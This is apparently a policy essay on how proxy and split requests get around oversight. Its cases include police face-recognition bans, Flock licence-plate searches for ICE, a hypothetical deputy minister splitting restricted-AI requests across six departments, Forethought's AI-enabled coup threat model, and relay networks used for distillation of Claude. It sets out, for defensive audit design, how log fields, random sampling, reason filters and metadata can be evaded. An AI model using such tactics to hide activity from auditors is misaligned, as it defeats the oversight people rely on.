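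Stanley works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which wants the programme shut down, but he bases his account of what followed on the department's own emails. They show that officers were still making ordinary proxy requests in November 2025, sending photographs to Project NOLA so that it could locate suspects. The researcher who obtained the emails found no order telling officers to stop. He has received no records from after November, and Stanley acknowledges that his belief that the practice continued into 2026 is an inference. The city council considered a law to endorse the arrangement but didn't pass it.

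### What the verbs cover

Vermont and 21 US cities and counties had banned police face recognition by May 2024, according to a trade association's count that MacMillan cites. Whether such a ban covers a search by another agency depends mostly on which actions its wording prohibits.

San Francisco's original ban made it unlawful for a city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition technology or any information obtained from it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019) reports. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors later narrowed the rule on the technology to cover only city-issued software or devices. San Francisco doesn't issue Daly City's software, so a search run on that software now falls under the rule on information. ACLU of Northern California's *Model Legislation for a Ban on Facial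 Recognition (or Other Surveillance Technology)* uses the same four verbs and also applies them to information.

None of San Francisco's five requests returned a match, so a lawyer could argue that the officers never obtained any information. The department conceded the breach instead. A text that the City of Berkeley (2019) put before its council leaves less room for that argument. It adds "request" to the list, so an officer who asks for a search breaks the ban even if the search finds nothing. The text does exempt evidence about a specific crime that the police receive without having intentionally solicited it.

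A rule that covers only the "use" of face recognition is the easiest kind to dispute. After a member of the public complained about officers who had sent photographs to Project NOLA, the New Orleans police replied that this wasn't a "use" of face recognition and dismissed the complaints. Stanley calls that ludicrous. Morales read the NYPD's rules on use more broadly, finding that the detective's dealings with the fire marshal had broken them.

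| What the rule forbids | Asking another agency for a search | Receiving a match nobody requested |
|---|---|---|
| Owning or paying for the technology | Not covered | Not covered |
| Using the technology | Disputed | Probably not covered |
| Requesting a search or its results | Covered, even if there is no match | Not covered |
| Obtaining or receiving information from it | Covered if a result comes back | Covered, unless there is an exception |
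| Using information from it | Covered once somebody acts on the result | Covered once somebody acts on it |

Some cities deliberately left room in their bans for face recognition searches run by other agencies. The Markup looked at 17 bans and found six cities where officials said police could still get information from face recognition. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts databases and technology that another government body operates, and Boston, Madison and Alameda have similar wording. Alameda's assistant city manager said the FBI's software might help in a crime spree, but that the city wouldn't be paying for it or "directly seeking" it. Madison police can also use face recognition provided by businesses, while Easthampton accepts it from other police forces but not from businesses.

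The police chief of Northampton, Massachusetts, believed that her officers could take results from both. An ACLU lawyer disagreed, because the city's ban forbids spending any resources on face recognition, including staff time, and has no exceptions. On his reading, an officer who spends ten minutes on someone else's search result breaks the ban. The ban's wording would probably be the hardest to get around if anyone enforced it that way.

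### Who found out

San Francisco's supervisors learned of the five requests because the law requires the police to report on themselves. The report therefore lists only the requests that the police knew to include and chose to disclose. The city did not act on the report. The main threat of enforcement comes from private parties, who can sue if the city doesn't correct a violation within 30 days of being notified. Secure Justice sued about a year after the supervisors received the report.

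In the other three cities, outsiders made most of the discoveries. Reporters exposed Austin's emails and the New Orleans alerts, and a defence lawyer made the discovery in New York. New York's council had asked the police about breaches in February 2025, while the protester's case was still before the court. A deputy commissioner conceded only in general terms that officers hadn't always followed policy perfectly, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Clarification on facial recognition website and discussion of protocol breaches* (2025).

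An audit can miss the main activity, as one did in New Orleans. The federal audit of the city's face recognition policy counted 19 requests in 2023, one of which produced a match that helped investigators. Some investigators told the auditors they were reluctant to make more requests because the results were slow and rarely useful. ASIS International points out that the audit didn't mention Project NOLA. An earlier official count, reported in Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*, found 13 uses and no arrests between October 2022 and July 2023. Officers were starting to get alerts on their phones during this period, but anyone reading those figures would have concluded that the police had more or less given up on face recognition.

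The auditors counted requests made through the approved route, but a proxy request is logged with the agency that runs the search. A report of the New York fire marshal's search could still be printed in November 2024, five months after the search, but it recorded the fire department's use of Clearview. An audit of the NYPD's own searches would have shown only that they found nobody. Leander's searches were likewise logged in Leander's account, over which Austin's council has no authority.

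An auditor on the principal's side has a better chance of detecting these searches from the case files. The auditor can check how the police first got the suspect's name, especially where their own search had failed. Morales wrote that even a cursory inquiry about the identification would have led prosecutors to the emails, which the detective had all along. The prosecutors didn't ask until the defence prompted them, more than four months after the defendant's first court appearance. Auditors can't rely on trials to reveal these searches either. MacMillan reports that in most places prosecutors don't have to tell defendants that an algorithm identified them, and The Markup describes Miami arrest reports that attributed identifications only to "investigative means".

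Penalties have been rare. Boudin refused to use the San Francisco match, and New York's prosecutors lost a case over their handling of the evidence. Internal reviews of officers have led to no announced punishment, and a complaint against officers in New Orleans was dismissed. New York's inspector general can investigate and make recommendations, and earlier recommended that the NYPD name every agency with which it can share surveillance data, according to the New York City Department of Investigation. An auditor could use such a list to decide where to look for proxy requests, provided it also included the agencies that send data to the NYPD.

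### Is it just one force helping another?

Police forces routinely help each other, and most people would want them to. Sena's intelligence centre isn't subject to San Francisco's ban, so its search was lawful where it took place. He told MacMillan that he didn't want to make anyone violate their own policy, but that if he identified a potential murder suspect, "we are not going to just sit on it". Supporters of the New Orleans cameras say the cameras have contributed to a pronounced drop in crime (The Marshall Project, 2025). In Pittsburgh, councillor Ricky Burgess called the city's ban "window dressing" when it passed, and told his colleagues that help from another agency would still be legal, as it is in similar cities.

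This defence is strong for Sena but weak for the officers in Austin. The Leander officer may have been free to run the search, but Austin had told its employees not to use the result. The Austin and San Francisco police departments both said that nobody had authorised their explicit requests, and neither defended them as normal cooperation. Austin also allowed an officer facing an imminent threat to go to the city manager.

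A search run by another agency can also lack the checks that made the technology tolerable. The NYPD's current policy requires a second investigator to review each possible match and a supervisor to approve it. The fire marshal's software returned hundreds of results, and he did not explain in his emails how he chose one red-haired teenager. Clearview's chief executive warned customers in 2023 that sharing results with people who lack training could lead to more mistakes.

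Techdirt thinks the problem with bulletins is easy to solve. The intelligence centre could flag the ones that come from cities with bans, and police could discard results they aren't supposed to have. Flagging bulletins does seem easy. Discarding results is harder, because an officer who has read a name will still know it and may soon find another reason to suspect the same person. San Francisco's police said their officers had recognised the gunman before the match arrived. That may well be true, but an auditor could check it only with a record made before the match.

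## Requests spread over departments, and what access audits see

Each officer in the face recognition cases relied on another agency. A senior official in a ministry or an AI company may not need outside help, because they can divide a request among departments that report to them. Each department then gets its own piece approved.

### Six acceptable requests

Suppose a deputy minister wants a file on a journalist who has embarrassed her. Her ministry has a restricted model that can search and combine government records, but the rules forbid using it to investigate critics. So she asks six departments for different parts of the file, and each department submits its request to its own reviewer.

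| Department | What it wants from the model | Reason it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Press | Summaries of a year's reporting on the ministry | Media review |
| Legal | Court records involving news organisations | Litigation risk |
| Finance | Payments to media companies | Spending review |
| Events | Names that recur on guest lists | Invitations |
| Security | Staff contacts with reporters | Leak prevention |
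| Records | A timeline of past disclosures | Archive work |

The finance reviewer correctly finds that finance staff may analyse payments to media companies. The other five reviewers make similar checks, also without error. The requests are objectionable only because one person will read all six answers, and the forms don't require anyone to disclose this. The staff who file the requests may not know about one another.

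### The fear of exclusive access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group could seize a country if it alone had AI that surpassed the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy. If many people had such systems, they could keep each other in check. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said a head of state's circle would gain a big advantage over courts and legislatures if it controlled powerful AI and denied it to its opponents.

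Forethought expects that fewer organisations will be able to afford the strongest models, and that those organisations will let fewer of their staff use the dangerous capabilities. Once AI systems do the research themselves, the employees who now need access would no longer need it. A chief executive might get around the restrictions by demanding unmonitored access, perhaps by arguing that monitoring slows work down or creates legal risk. A head of state could cite national security.

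The argument relies on hypothetical scenarios, such as a government project whose director replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Forethought also said in April 2025 that the danger required AI far more capable than anything then available. Someone who can demand unmonitored access doesn't need to divide a request into six. Splitting is more useful to people just below that level, who can give orders to several departments but can't waive the review. Organisations should probably abolish exemptions for their leaders, but leaders who lose them would then have more reason to split requests.

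Forethought's main safeguard is to give several independent parties the same capabilities. Where that is too dangerous, those parties should at least be able to monitor how others use the capabilities. Forethought also wants developers to log use and review the logs for patterns, with each user's role and duties in mind, because some misuse "might only become apparent over many sessions of usage". For AI research that could be either legitimate or sabotage, it suggests that developers either allow the work and later check it against the person's official duties, or train the model to refuse until several people have signed off. It treats whistleblower protection as a last resort.

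Checking each request against the requester's duties would catch a finance officer who asked about court records, but it would miss the deputy minister, because all six of her departments ask for things within their duties.

Nobody has publicly documented a case of an official, in a government or at an AI developer, splitting a request for a restricted AI system among departments. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a successful split leaves nothing but approved requests, which give little reason for an inquiry. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, government contracts also often require AI companies to keep no data, in which case the company would have nothing to review.

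### What a random sample catches

If the ministry's auditors read a random 5 per cent of all requests, each of the six has a 0.95 chance of going unread. The chance that all six go unread is 0.95⁶, or 0.735, so the auditors have a 26.5 per cent chance of reading at least one.

Each request is acceptable on its own, so auditors need to see at least two. The probability of seeing none is 0.735, and the probability of seeing exactly one is 6 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵, or 0.232, which leaves 3.3 per cent for two or more. The chance of seeing all six is one in 64 million. Auditors who read a fifth of the log would have a 34 per cent chance of seeing two or more, rising to 89 per cent if they read half.

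Even then, the auditors would see two entries, such as a spending review and a set of invitations, from different departments and with different reasons. Nothing connects the entries unless they share a field. Random sampling works well for faults visible in a single entry, such as a missing signature, but neither of these entries has such a fault.

### Joining the whole log

An auditor could instead sort the full access log by originator (who first asked for the work), beneficiary (who gets the answer), case number and capability granted. If the departments fill in these fields honestly, sorting by originator puts all six requests under the deputy minister's name. The capability field then helps the auditor work out what the requests allow in combination. The deputy minister may have originated hundreds of other requests that year, but a shared case number would reduce how many the auditor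 has to read.

Now suppose the departments fill in their entries less honestly. Press, legal and finance name the deputy minister as originator, while the other three name their own managers. Finance and events list her office as the beneficiary, and events and security share a case number. No field now connects more than three requests. An auditor can still link press and legal to finance by originator, finance to events by beneficiary, and events to security by case number. This connects five of the six requests, missing only the one from the records department. But if finance had named itself as the beneficiary, the auditor would find only a group of three and a separate pair.

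Vague entries cause the opposite problem, which is too many matches. If all six departments write "the ministry" as the beneficiary, their requests match each other and nearly everything else in the log. The ministry can reduce both problems by relying less on what people type. Its software can automatically record the account, the time and the capability, accept only case numbers that exist, and deliver the answer only to the named beneficiary. The originator is harder to record, because only the people involved know who asked them to make the request.

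Auditors look for split government purchases in a similar way. Suppose an office must invite bids for any purchase above $10,000 and buys $24,000 worth of laptops in three orders of $8,000. Auditors can sort orders by buyer, supplier and date, add up those that fall close together, and read the files when the total exceeds the limit. As with split cash deposits, a match doesn't prove that the office split the purchase to avoid the rule.

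Purchases are easier to link to each other than AI requests. The supplier keeps its own invoices, so a buyer can't easily misstate where the money went. The deputy minister's six departments all use the same supplier, so sharing one is not evidence that their requests are connected.

### Plate searches for immigration agents

The best public evidence on how reason fields work comes from licence-plate readers. Flock Safety, a US company, has more than 120,000 cameras that use AI to record passing vehicles, according to the ACLU (2026). Police forces own the data from their cameras and can let other forces search it. Officers must enter a reason for each search.

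*Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, explains that each search is recorded in the log of the force that ran it and in the log of each force whose cameras it covered. This gives outsiders a chance to notice a proxy request, whereas Leander's face searches for Austin were logged only in Leander's account.

In 2025, anonymous researchers used a records request to obtain the Danville, Illinois, police department's log of searches in Flock's license plate camera network. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported that the log contained more than 4,000 searches that local and state police ran for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had no contract with Flock, but officers had typed "ICE", "immigration" and "ICE WARRANT" as their reasons.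 The searches ran from June 2024 to early May 2025, and Illinois law forbids using plate data for immigration enforcement, according to Reason.

The 4,000 figure is based on the labels officers gave their searches. It omits searches done as the same kind of favour but labelled "investigation", and it may include some that had nothing to do with immigration. The log also covers only searches that reached one town's cameras. The Barbed Wire's *Texas Police Are Running Constitutionally Questionable AI License Plate Searches for ICE* counted 307 immigration searches by Texas forces in the log and warned there could be more elsewhere.

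In Washington state, the UW researchers asked 48 police agencies for their records. They found that somebody at the Yakima County sheriff's office had run two searches on 23 May 2025 with the reason "ICE", covering 89 camera networks. The searches appeared in the logs of at least ten other agencies. Police in Kent had typed "HSI assist", referring to Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency, and police in Renton had typed the name of a special agent. These officers were in effect recording who the search was for, though the system had no field for that. State law restricts police help with civil immigration enforcement, and the researchers think the Yakima searches almost certainly broke it.

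Some agencies had never looked at their own logs. Arlington, Everett, Kent, Medina and Tukwila refused to release the record of outside searches, arguing that it wasn't a public record because staff had not reviewed it. Sedro-Woolley replied that it had never run a report, so no records existed.

Two other routes get around the reason field. According to the ACLU of Colorado, police in Loveland, Colorado, admitted sharing their search portal with a federal agent working for ICE. More than two dozen searches for ICE are logged under the Loveland police, with no distinction between the agent and the officers. Flock's cameras can also compare every passing plate with national watch lists, and the EFF, a digital rights group, found that one of these lists targets immigrants on ICE's behalf. These matches are automatic, so nobody runs a search or enters a reason.

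### 299 searches in San Francisco

San Francisco's police found a longer chain in May 2026. California forbids police to share plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies, but the city's force had given the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center access to its data. The centre, which ran the face search on the force's bulletin in 2020, had in turn given access to analysts at the Western States Information Network, a federally funded group in Sacramento that helps police across the western states. Mission Local (2026) reported that those analysts searched San Francisco's data for outside agencies, including the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Internal Revenue Service and the Idaho state police, for reasons ranging from homicide to poaching.

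A routine audit found 299 improper searches over about a year, or 0.005 per cent of the total, according to the police statement quoted in KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. That implies roughly six million searches. An auditor who read 1,000 of them at random would have had about a 5 per cent chance of seeing any of the 299. A 5 per cent sample would almost certainly have included some, but the auditor would have had to read about 300,000 entries. Minutes of the San Francisco Police Commission (2026) record that the improper entries mentioned federal agencies, so an auditor could search for those agencies' names instead.

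Flock's spokesman told KTVU that the audit logs had exposed the problem and that "this is how accountability is designed to work". The logs contained what the auditors needed, but the same searches had gone to between 531 and 763 other agencies, and San Francisco's police believe they were the first to notice. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) reports that in Mountain View, more than 250 California agencies ran about 600,000 unauthorised searches over more than a year because Flock had switched on a sharing setting without telling the police.

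San Francisco was also lucky that the intermediaries wrote down whom they were helping. The Western States network said its analysts didn't know about the California law, which would explain why they did so. People who know they are breaking a rule have a reason to write something else. The audit also couldn't trace what happened to the results afterwards. The police said ICE was not among the agencies that had asked, but Mission Local pointed out that one of those agencies could have passed the data on.

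### How the logs have changed

Since 404 Media's report, Flock has changed both what officers must enter and what other forces can read. Flock Safety (2026) told the Palo Alto police that in July 2025 it began blocking searches in California if the reason contained certain words about immigration or reproductive healthcare. The ACLU says officers soon learned that a search would go through if they entered "investigation", or even "hehehe", as the reason. A filter like this may stop somebody who doesn't know the rule, but everyone else learns to leave out the words that exposed the 4,000 searches.

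In December 2025 Flock made officers choose an offence type from a list. The ACLU objects that this hands officers a menu of acceptable answers, whether or not they are true. The list still helps when officers answer honestly, because standard wording is much easier to count than free text. 404 Media later found that Florida's wildlife officers had chosen entries such as "Immigration (civil/administrative) - I.C.E." for searches that each covered more than 5,000 networks.

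Flock has also reduced what outsiders can learn from search records. In October 2025, *Policy Pulse* (Thomas, 2025) announced that police could leave the reason and case number out of the search records they publish. Then a website began collecting logs that police had released under public-records laws. In response, Flock executive Colwell (2025) told police customers in an email, *What you Need to Know About Recent Online Disclosures*, that the logs of outside searches would no longer include the officer's name, the plate or the free-text reason. They would still include the searching agency, the date, the offence type and a unique number for each search. Colwell said the change would protect officers and active investigations.

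It isn't clear how fully Flock carried this out. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*, from the campaign site Have I Been Flocked, quotes a police reply that names and plates disappeared on 11 December. But Flock Safety states on a product page that the logs of outside searches include reasons and case numbers. San Francisco's auditors could still see references to federal agencies in May 2026, though some of those entries may have predated the change.

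If Flock did what Colwell described, a force can no longer link outside agencies' searches by officer, plate or reason. It can't link them by search number either, because each search has a different one. According to Have I Been Flocked's *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same*, the auditor is supposed to phone the searching agency and give it the number. In a proxy request, that agency is the intermediary.

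Under Flock's latest changes, every police search will need a case code by the end of 2026, except in emergencies, which Flock will flag for review (Langley, 2026, *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*). A case code is better than a stated reason because an auditor can open the case and see whether the search belongs there. An officer doing a favour could still enter the number of an unrelated case, and would be caught only if somebody checked.

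Langley, Flock's chief executive, is also requiring all police customers to use software that flags abnormal searches. Savannah's police fired six employees in August 2026 after the voluntary version exposed misuse. They were accused of looking up friends and family and of letting an outside officer use the city's cameras (Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about (not) giving your*). The ACLU replies that nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the software could be catching 95 per cent of them or 5 per cent.

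### Controls that cross departments

A central register would hold every department's requests in one log with the same fields, so requests from different departments could be linked. In its *Policy ideas*, Forethought proposes that the US government log all its use of AI, treat the logs as federal records, and have software flag suspicious activity to oversight bodies. The government would have to keep the register itself wherever its contracts stop the AI company from keeping data. The Washington towns show that a register helps only if somebody reads it.

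Two-person approval does less to expose a split request if both approvers work in the same department. Two approvers in finance, for example, see the finance request but none of the other five. It works better if the second approver comes from outside the department. Suppose the ministry draws the second approver for each request at random from a pool of 20 people who cover all departments. The chance that all six requests go to different people is (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 × 15) ÷ 20⁶, or 44 per cent, so there is a 56 per cent chance that somebody sees at least two of them. With a pool of five, somebody always does. Both chances are much higher than the 3.3 per cent from the random audit, and the approver sees each request before the model answers it. The approver still has to remember the earlier request and see the connection.

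A reviewer with access to every department's files could also ask each manager who wanted the work done. The reviewer can't report to the deputy minister or to anyone whose requests they review. Forethought wants the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to have more capacity to examine AI in national security. It also recommends that developers have a team try to defeat their safeguards under realistic conditions. A ministry could do the same by planting a harmless split request in its own log every few months and recording whether the reviewer finds it. This would give the ministry a detection rate, which the ACLU says is missing for Flock's software.

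Protected reporting covers what people know but never wrote down. An employee in the events department may realise that the guest lists have nothing to do with invitations, and could expose the whole scheme if they had a safe way to tell an oversight body. But when requests are split, each employee sees only a small part of the scheme, so most may see nothing worth reporting. Forethought adds that this safeguard will weaken as AI systems replace the staff who might have spoken up.

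### Who may read the register

A central register gives power to whoever can search it, because they can see what every department is looking into, including any investigation of the people in charge. The deputy minister could use it to find out whether anyone had noticed her. Colwell's concern about officers and active investigations is also reasonable, since a plate in a published log could warn a suspect.

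Flock responded by deleting the sensitive fields, but those are the ones an auditor needs. A better compromise would be to replace each name and case number with the same code wherever it appears in the log. An auditor could then see that one person originated six requests, but would need a second official's consent to learn who it was. The protection is imperfect because anyone who can identify one entry can identify all the others with the same code.

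The people who approve requests also shouldn't control the register. Forethought proposes that developers share logs and transcripts of powerful systems with several trusted groups, which could include legislators from more than one political party. If each group holds its own copy, a minister can't quietly edit or delete an entry. The register should also log everyone who searches it. A leader who is strong enough could still abolish the system, though abolishing a register that several groups hold would at least be a public act. Forethought accepts that a leader could remove many of its safeguards on the way to seizing power.

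The other objection is that secrecy rules forbid pooling such records, because officials may see classified work only if their jobs require it. This is a good reason to limit which departments can access the register, but a weaker reason to have no register, since a government can clear a few reviewers and make cross-department review their job. Forethought suggests that flags could go to congressional committees or to a body like the secret US court that supervises foreign-intelligence surveillance. Reviewers could also start with coded fields and open the classified request only when the codes match.

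For the most secret programmes, even the existence of a request may be classified. If an official runs two such programmes and no reviewer is cleared for both, no audit can combine their logs, and the official can split a request between them without anyone else being able to notice.

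## Resold and pooled accounts for commercial models

A company that sells access to an AI model has customers all over the world and, unlike a ministry comparing its own departments' requests, often can't tell who is behind an account. In China, where Anthropic and OpenAI ban the use of Claude and ChatGPT, people can buy access from sellers who have accounts elsewhere.

These sellers run relays, servers that forward many customers' requests through accounts that don't belong to those customers. For example, a programmer in Shenzhen might pay a relay operator for access to Claude. He sends his question to the operator's server, which passes it to Anthropic through one of a pool of accounts, perhaps one registered in Singapore. The answer comes back the same way. His next question may go through a different account, and another customer's question may go through the first one.

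This is a kind of proxy request, but unlike the penetration testing firm with the barred client, which was eligible for access, a relay uses accounts that only look eligible. Anthropic would close them if it knew who ran them.

### What each party sees

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, sorts the evidence a provider can use into four kinds: the text of the request, the identity behind the account, the network the request comes from, and the customer's behaviour over time. Relays can disguise the last three, but they can't hide the text because the model needs it to answer.

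| Party | Text of requests | Who the customer is | Behaviour over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Their own | Themselves | Their own use |
| Relay operator | Usually everything it forwards | Login and payment details | Use by all its customers |
| Model provider | Everything it receives | Only the pooled account's details | Whatever it can link |
| Cloud company offering the model | Everything it receives | Only the pooled account's details | Use on its own platform |

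The relay operator sees more of the traffic than anyone else, unless it only sells login details and never handles the requests. It also has the least reason to disclose what it sees. The customer can't see which account was used for a question or who kept a copy. Qian, in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, says that logs of these exchanges may now be bought and sold for uses ranging from training models to targeted fraud.

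A model's developer may not see all the requests its model receives. Amazon promises its cloud customers that it won't share their requests or the answers with the companies whose models it offers. If someone queries a model through its developer and through two cloud companies, each of the three firms sees only some of the requests.

Lawful routing services cause a similar problem. They give software makers a single connection to many companies' models and may send requests under their own credentials. CNAS points out that such a service has records that would identify the customer but doesn't have to share them. If the customer runs the routing software on its own machines, no third party has those records.

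### Anthropic's February disclosure

The best-known use of relays is distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Distillation is an ordinary technique. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Google distils its large Gemini models into its faster, cheaper Flash series, and that academics routinely distil companies' models in their research. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised distillation from adversarial distillation. Big developers generally forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers.

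In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of breaking this rule and the ban on access from China. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it was after | What led Anthropic to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe rewording | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
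| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | AI agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, use of tools | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its product plans |

These totals average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily produce. But Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which must have averaged several thousand exchanges each. Anthropic also described one relay network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. It didn't say how many of these accounts were among the 24,000.

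Distillation on this scale is a split request as well as a proxy request. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Nobody would refuse that prompt on its own, but Anthropic would refuse a customer who asked for tens of thousands of such answers to train a rival model.

The pieces are also more interchangeable than in the salary example, where blocking either total protects the secret. A developer that loses a tenth of its answers can still train on the rest. Catching a few accounts therefore achieves little, though stopping a campaign halfway still has some value.

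### How Anthropic linked the accounts

Some of DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods. A card used to pay for fifty accounts is good evidence that they are connected, but it identifies only the payer, who may be a relay operator with hundreds of customers. An honest company that buys accounts for its staff will also use one card.

The same accounts showed identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, in which one program spreads work across accounts so that none gets too much. It thought DeepSeek did this to get more answers, keep the service reliable and avoid detection. But a relay also balances load from ordinary customers, so synchronised accounts may point to a relay without identifying anyone behind it.

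Repeated prompts are more useful for detection because they remain visible after passing through a relay. Anthropic described variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Repetition can also be innocent. An app with 10,000 users may attach the same instructions to every question, and researchers who compare models send them all the same test.

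Anthropic therefore also looked at what the prompts were for. In some of its prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A developer needs many examples of such reasoning to train a reasoning model.

Anthropic linked accounts to named companies most directly through request metadata, the information sent with a request besides its text. It traced accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and connected others with Moonshot's senior staff. It didn't publish what the metadata contained, presumably because that would show future operators what to remove. This evidence depends on someone being careless, and US agencies have since reported that operators automatically strip identifying information from requests.

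In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms. Anthropic didn't name these companies, so outsiders can't ask them. This kind of evidence can still expose a large campaign whose activity on each platform is small. US companies are slow to share it because they are unsure how much sharing is allowed under antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may disclose about customers.

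CNAS proposes that companies exchange hashes, short codes computed from suspicious prompts. Two companies could then compare hashes to find out whether they had received the same prompt, without showing each other the text. The exchange would also need to include the routing services, which can see customers that the model companies can't.

### One campaign caught while it was running

Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still active, before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic could therefore see MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

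Anthropic makes no such claim about DeepSeek or Moonshot. It describes a later phase in which Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, but it doesn't say whether it noticed this at the time or worked it out from stored records. Some evidence of who ran a campaign can only come afterward. For example, an investigator can't compare a campaign's timing with a company's products until the company announces them.

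MiniMax's campaign accounted for about four-fifths of all the exchanges in the disclosure, even though Anthropic detected it early. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those exchanges came after it noticed the campaign, or whether it let the campaign continue in order to study it.

According to The Blaze's *America's adversaries are using top American tech* (2026), Anthropic said in September that it had attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July to DeepSeek, about 80 times DeepSeek's total in the February disclosure. DeepSeek may have greatly expanded its campaign, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising it. We can't tell which from the totals alone.

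### Team Cymru counts the relays

Anthropic could study only the requests that reached it, but Team Cymru, a security company that analyses internet traffic, looked at the relays from outside. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* reported Team Cymru's findings in September 2026.

The researchers used eight days of internet-scanning data, which records how servers respond when a program contacts them. They confirmed 10,867 relays, nearly all running one of two freely available programs, and later raised the count to more than 80,000. These counts don't measure the number of businesses, because one seller may run dozens of relays and a small team may run one for its own use. The first 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks, none of which hosted more than about 11 per cent, so no single hosting company could shut the trade down.

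Team Cymru then measured traffic at one cluster of relays in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays. They uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7. That is about 13 addresses per relay, though a whole office can share one address.

Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. Team Cymru said that this much data could be consistent with automated, large-scale querying, but it could not read the prompts or answers and so could not confirm distillation or other abuse.

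The ratio doesn't help much with that question, because a coding assistant may also upload far more than it downloads, sending a large part of a program with every request and getting back a few corrected lines. Settling it would require comparing Team Cymru's list of relays with the prompts that Anthropic received from them. The affected AI companies could do this, because Team Cymru has given them the addresses.

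### Who buys from relays, and why

Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, thinks that Anthropic and the White House have both misread the relay market. In April, a White House memo accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Qian says a much larger market exists beyond the few laboratories accused. Its customers include professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists who want a better model than they can otherwise get. Some pay as little as 10 per cent of the official price.

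This is a persuasive explanation of why there are so many relays. A handful of laboratories wouldn't need sellers who advertise to the public, and CNAS found that the top reseller of Claude access had made more than 50,000 sales on shopping platforms. But neither source shows how much of the traffic comes from laboratories, and a single laboratory could send more requests than thousands of students.

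Ordinary customers also make distillation harder to detect. Their money keeps the relays running, and their questions about code or translation hide the repetitive queries used for distillation. A monitor that looks for distillation should ignore a student who asks for help with an essay. But if the student is in China, Anthropic's access rule bars her, so closing her account is a false positive for distillation detection even though it correctly enforces the access rule. A provider that reports a false-positive rate for its relay controls needs to state which rule it is measuring against.

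Some companies relay customers' requests to another company's model without the customers' knowledge. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its own Kimi model. According to The Blaze, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days, through more than 5,000 accounts located mostly in Singapore and Japan. That averages fewer than 60 requests per account, or about six a day, so a limit on each account's use would have to be extremely strict to catch it.

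According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did something similar. Its customers included an IT operator at a Russian government agency linked to the defence ministry, whose requests exposed working passwords for a government database. Police in a Chinese city used what they believed was DeepSeek to build a case management system. Anthropic would have refused both, but neither had asked for Claude. They resemble the San Francisco police who received a face match they said they hadn't requested, except that these users couldn't tell where the answers came from.

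Other abuse is aimed at harmful output rather than training or resale under another name. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold credentials stolen from real account holders for OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. Customers used the service to make sexual deepfakes of people who hadn't consented. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports that military researchers had Claude write 16 tools for suppressing Taiwan's air defences. A single answer to that kind of request may be harmful by itself, so an ordinary filter has a chance of catching it.

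### What the US agencies recommend

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. It calls relays "transfer stations" and says the companies also share premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

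The advisory asks AI companies to look for signs of such sharing. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the main signs, each of which can have an innocent explanation.

| Signal in the advisory | What it may indicate | Who else might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Use day and night with no idle periods | A program collecting answers, or many users on one account | A firm whose AI agents work overnight |
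| A new subscription that quickly reaches maximum use | An account bought for a pool | A developer starting a large project |
| One person's subscription with a company's volume | Resale or sharing | Someone running several coding agents |
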